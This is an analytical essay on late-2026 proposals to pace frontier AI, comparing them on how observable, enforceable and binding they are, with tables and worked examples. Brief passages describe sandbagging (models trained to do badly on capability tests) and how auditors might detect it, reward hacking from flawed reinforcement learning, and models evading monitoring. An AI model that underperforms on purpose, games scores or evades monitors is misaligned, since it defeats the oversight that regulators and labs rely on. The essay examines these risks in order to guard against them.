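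The 1,224 lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, which would provide the means to make such rules work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In an early count, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy because it committed them to nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought its wording was far too mild for the danger.

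### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
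3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own, and two companies could pass very different tests. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors face legal liability if they approve false figures.

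Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It sets no penalties, and a company can stop complying at any time. That makes it similar to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, though the accord adds outside audits. Most of the leading American developers have signed, but Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, and no Chinese company took part.

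The accord also leaves out speed. A lab could pass every audit while moving more of its chips to capability research. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law later, but Gan points out that each lab would still choose its own speed.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30 Amodei published an outline for a law covering frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes its five principles:

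1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits evaluators with access like an employee's, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. Labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
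5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without the required safety measures.

These rules would be much stronger than the accord because evaluators could see inside the labs and companies could not opt out. Blocking a model that cost billions of dollars to train would also be a serious penalty. However, the essay gives no values for the thresholds, and an American law would not bind Chinese labs.

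The effect of the waiting period depends on how often labs finish new models. Suppose a lab finishes one every seven weeks, the gap between Anthropic's last two major releases. Without a wait, the best model available to its researchers is at most seven weeks old. With a 60-day wait, it is between 9 and 16 weeks old, and with a 90-day wait, between 13 and 20. Researchers would always be one or two models behind, but they would still get a better model every seven weeks.

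Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the proposed waits too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a wait of about nine months. A fixed wait slows labs most when progress is fastest, because more generations of models fit into it.

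Labs might also get around the words "significantly more capable" by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one in use 90 days earlier. The likely exemption for safety research is harder to police, since someone would have to decide which experiments qualify.

Zvi supports the principles but worries that companies could game the risk assessments. Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another for its own policy. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI is more suspicious of Anthropic's motives, noting that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted, a draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's essay takes nearly the opposite position on both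 points. If Congress considers a bill that gives the government real power to block models, what Anthropic's lobbyists do will be better evidence of the company's motives than the draft or the essay.

### Limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

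OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. The new proposal adds a way to measure that growth, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that labs should agree not to lower a model's perplexity below a certain level until they have made a specific advance in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the reasoning that models write out. On OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next piece of code rose from 37 to 40 and then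 47 percent. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, which is log-perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

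| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Labs could put more effort into the kind of training that the limit doesn't count, which is the same problem the 1922 battleship treaty had. Kaplan warns that this shift could itself be dangerous, because flawed reinforcement learning can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

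Pachocki admits that perplexity misses progress after pretraining and is hard to compare between labs that use different data. Altman and Brockman would combine it with other tests, so Kaplan's objection applies less strongly to their full proposal. Kaplan prefers capability benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one.

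The proposal's larger weakness is enforcement. It relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives government no specific role, as Diario TI notes. A lab that crossed the limit would face no penalty except criticism.

### A limit on risk, or a ban

The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule would limit risk directly. Under its safety-case regime, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and might require each company to stay below 1 percent a month.

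The monthly limit would permit an extremely high risk. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If three companies stayed at the limit, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent in about 17 months and about 64 percent in 34 months, so a monthly limit alone doesn't cap the total risk.

The limit is attractive because a company could meet it in whatever way worked best. It might slow down, use a less efficient but safer design, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved. Of these, a rule on compute rewards only slowing down. Substitution would also be less of a problem, because assessors would count every source of danger.

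But nobody can measure the risk that the rule limits. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators can't reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case. According to Common Dreams, they fear that Amodei's plan would let companies continue dangerously with official approval. The same objection applies to a safety-case regime if its assessors are weak.

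A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid most of these judgments. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place.

A pause is easier to check than a risk limit, just as the ban on intermediate-range missiles was easier to check than a ceiling on their number would have been. The comparison fits the permanent ban less well, because inspectors could measure a missile's range, while models already surpass people at some tasks and not at others. Both parts of the bill would bind only developers under American jurisdiction.

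### A 25 percent safety floor

Other proposals would regulate how labs use their resources. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests that safety research get at least 25 percent of a company's total compute, including the compute that serves customers. This is the stricter proposal for a lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers, because 25 percent of the total is half of its research compute.

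An imaginary lab has 1,000 units of compute and uses 500 for customers and 500 for research. Safety gets 6 percent of the research compute, or 30 units, the same share as at Anthropic in July 2026. To reach the floor of 250 units, the lab would have to use another 220 for safety.

| | Customers | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 500 | 470 | 30 |
| All 220 units come from capability research | 500 | 250 | 250 |
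| All 220 units come from customers | 280 | 470 | 250 |
| The lab relabels 120 units and takes 100 from customers: its report | 400 | 350 | 250 |
| The same case: what the chips really do | 400 | 470 | 130 |

Greenblatt's formula implies that capability progress would slow by about 25 percent if all the shifted compute came from capability research and no staff moved, but would not slow at all if the compute came from serving customers. If the lab only relabels capability research as safety research, it would report that capability research has fallen by a quarter when it hasn't changed.

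The 120 relabeled units might be work that makes models both safer and more useful, so the lab might not be lying. To detect the relabeling, an auditor would have to count the hours that every chip ran, including rented chips, match a sample of jobs to code and results, and decide what each job was for. A record of how the lab classified the same jobs before the rule would help.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could draw the line between safety and capability research. It proposes instead that labs publish any code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A lab that used this compute for capability research would then bear the full cost of work that also benefited its rivals. Auditors would mostly have to check that the lab had published the work.

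This clever solution could make the safety research less useful, because labs would avoid experiments on their newest systems if publishing the results revealed how those systems work. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a floor of about 5 percent, let researchers ask auditors to keep some details private, and raise the floor to 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

Publication helps because it keeps any lab from getting ahead. In Gan's race model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Publishing only the safety work would have a much smaller effect, because labs would keep their most valuable discoveries secret.

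### What a cap would add

A floor sets a share of compute, so capability research can keep growing with the lab. Suppose the lab in the example takes all 220 units from capability research and its compute then triples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025. Capability research would be back to its original 470 units after about seven months and reach 750 after a year. A cap of 250 units on capability research would prevent this growth.

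The AI Futures Project would get a similar result by also requiring labs to use 70 percent of their compute for customers. With 25 percent for safety, only 5 percent would remain for capability research. This limit is still a share of compute, but a much lower one. The project assumes that safety research would contribute as much to capability as another 5 percent of compute. In the example, capability research would then have the equivalent of 100 units, and progress would slow by about half if staff stay where they are.

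A cap also gives a lab more to gain from cheating, since each hidden unit of compute becomes a larger share of its capability research. A lab could count an outside company as a customer, have it generate training data, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data.

Most existing compute rules are thresholds used to decide which models get extra scrutiny, the purpose described in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A cap would instead prohibit a lab from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. The number would be hard to choose. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, but Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, so a cap at that level would not have stopped them.

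A lower cap on each training run would still leave labs other ways to make progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that labs were already turning from larger pretraining runs to models that use more compute to reason about each answer. A cap on all capability research would therefore work better than a cap on single runs, and it would have to fall as methods improved.

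*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, mentions another option, a limit on how many chips one company may hold. Outsiders could monitor this more easily than any of the other options, but it would also restrict serving customers and safety research.

### What auditors can verify

Outsiders can count a lab's chips more easily than they can learn what the chips are doing, just as missile launchers are easier to count than their warheads. An evaluator with access to internal records can check when a large training run started or stopped and roughly how much compute it used. Billing and traffic records can show how much compute served customers.

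The purpose of an experiment is much harder to establish, even for an evaluator who can read the code and interview the staff. The evaluator also needs to see every cluster, including rented ones, because complete records from one data center don't show what was run in another.

Capability limits require tests of unreleased models, and a lab could train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested task and by reviewing the lab's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient to verify how labs divide their compute, if penalties were harsh enough.

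None of these rules would work without access to the labs, and so far the labs have decided how much access to give. An international agreement would be even harder to enforce. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a country that breaks a compute agreement when AI can already improve itself very quickly. Taking days to stop the country could be fatal, and it might have secretly disabled any shutdown mechanism on its chips. A lab exceeding its research share is a less extreme case, since auditors could take weeks to discover it without disaster.

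The table judges each proposal by the five conditions. The ratings assume that a law would include penalties and adequate access for auditors.

| Proposal | Others can observe it | Covers substitutes | Breach is costly | Slow to leave | Main rivals inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Partly | No | No | No | Most American labs |
| Amodei's principles | Mostly | Mostly, if thresholds cover finished models | Yes | Yes | American labs |
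| Altman and Brockman's limits | Only if labs share results | Partly | No | No | Only labs that agree |
| Safety-case regime | Operations yes, risk no | Yes | Yes | Yes | American labs |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Pause yes, superintelligence less so | Mostly | Yes | Yes | American labs |
| 25 percent safety floor | Chips yes, purpose poorly | No | Yes | Yes | American labs |
| Cap on capability compute | Chips yes, purpose poorly | Partly | Yes | Yes | American labs |

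A law is "slow to leave" only for companies. Congress or a new administration could still weaken it.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Antitrust law makes it risky for labs to set common limits themselves. Competitors can harm customers by agreeing to delay better products, even if they never discuss prices. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

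On September 18, 2026, before the companies signed the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

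A signed limit on research would be stronger evidence of an agreement than public statements of support. The Justice Department judges some joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared method for testing models seems easier to defend this way than a promise to train fewer of them. Gan's model supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless.

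A law setting the limit would avoid much of the problem, because each lab would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with its rivals. This is a practical advantage of Amodei's plan over Altman and Brockman's.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). He also opposes binding AI regulation, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so Congress might have to override a veto. That takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, so even if they all agreed, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

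Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Wiblin thinks large majorities might support rules against model theft, and perhaps whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting. These would make labs more secure and easier to observe without slowing AI development.

The AI Futures Project believes the government could require pacing now with almost no preparation. A commenter on its blog disputes the legal basis, pointing out that no existing statute explicitly covers compute allocation or capability caps. The Supreme Court has also refused to let the president use emergency economic powers to impose peacetime tariffs, which suggests it might not accept those powers as grounds for an AI speed limit.

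China's foreign ministry criticized Amodei's campaign, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei had called for both a slowdown and tighter controls on chip exports to China, so Beijing's hostility doesn't show that it would refuse a limit that applied equally to both countries. China's safety framework warns that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

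### Large firms, regulators and rivals abroad

The American Conservative argues that pacing rules would create a cartel of established companies, because new ones couldn't afford to comply. Hot Air adds that Anthropic's draft legislation defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, which could include models far behind the leaders. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework Anthropic published in June applied the same threshold only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. That would exempt most start-ups, but it would not help a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up. A wait or cap that binds everyone could preserve the leaders' advantage.

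Critics also question the regulators' independence. The American Conservative notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose cofounder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such ties are a good reason for government to license several evaluators and choose which one inspects each lab, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could shut it down (reported in Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The objection applies most to rules that depend on judgment, such as safety cases and the power to block a model. Requiring labs to spend a fixed share of compute on safety is cruder, but it leaves officials less room to favor one company, since the same percentage applies to all.

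The third objection is that American limits would hand the lead to China. If Chinese labs kept their current pace and a safety floor slowed American progress by 25 percent, a six-month American lead would last about two years. If a floor and a customer minimum together slowed American progress by half, the lead would last about one year.

Chinese labs might also slow down, however. They learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, and the AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would leave them less to copy or steal. How much this would slow them is unknown. The effect would shrink as Chinese labs made more discoveries of their own, and it would not help American labs if they had already lost their lead.
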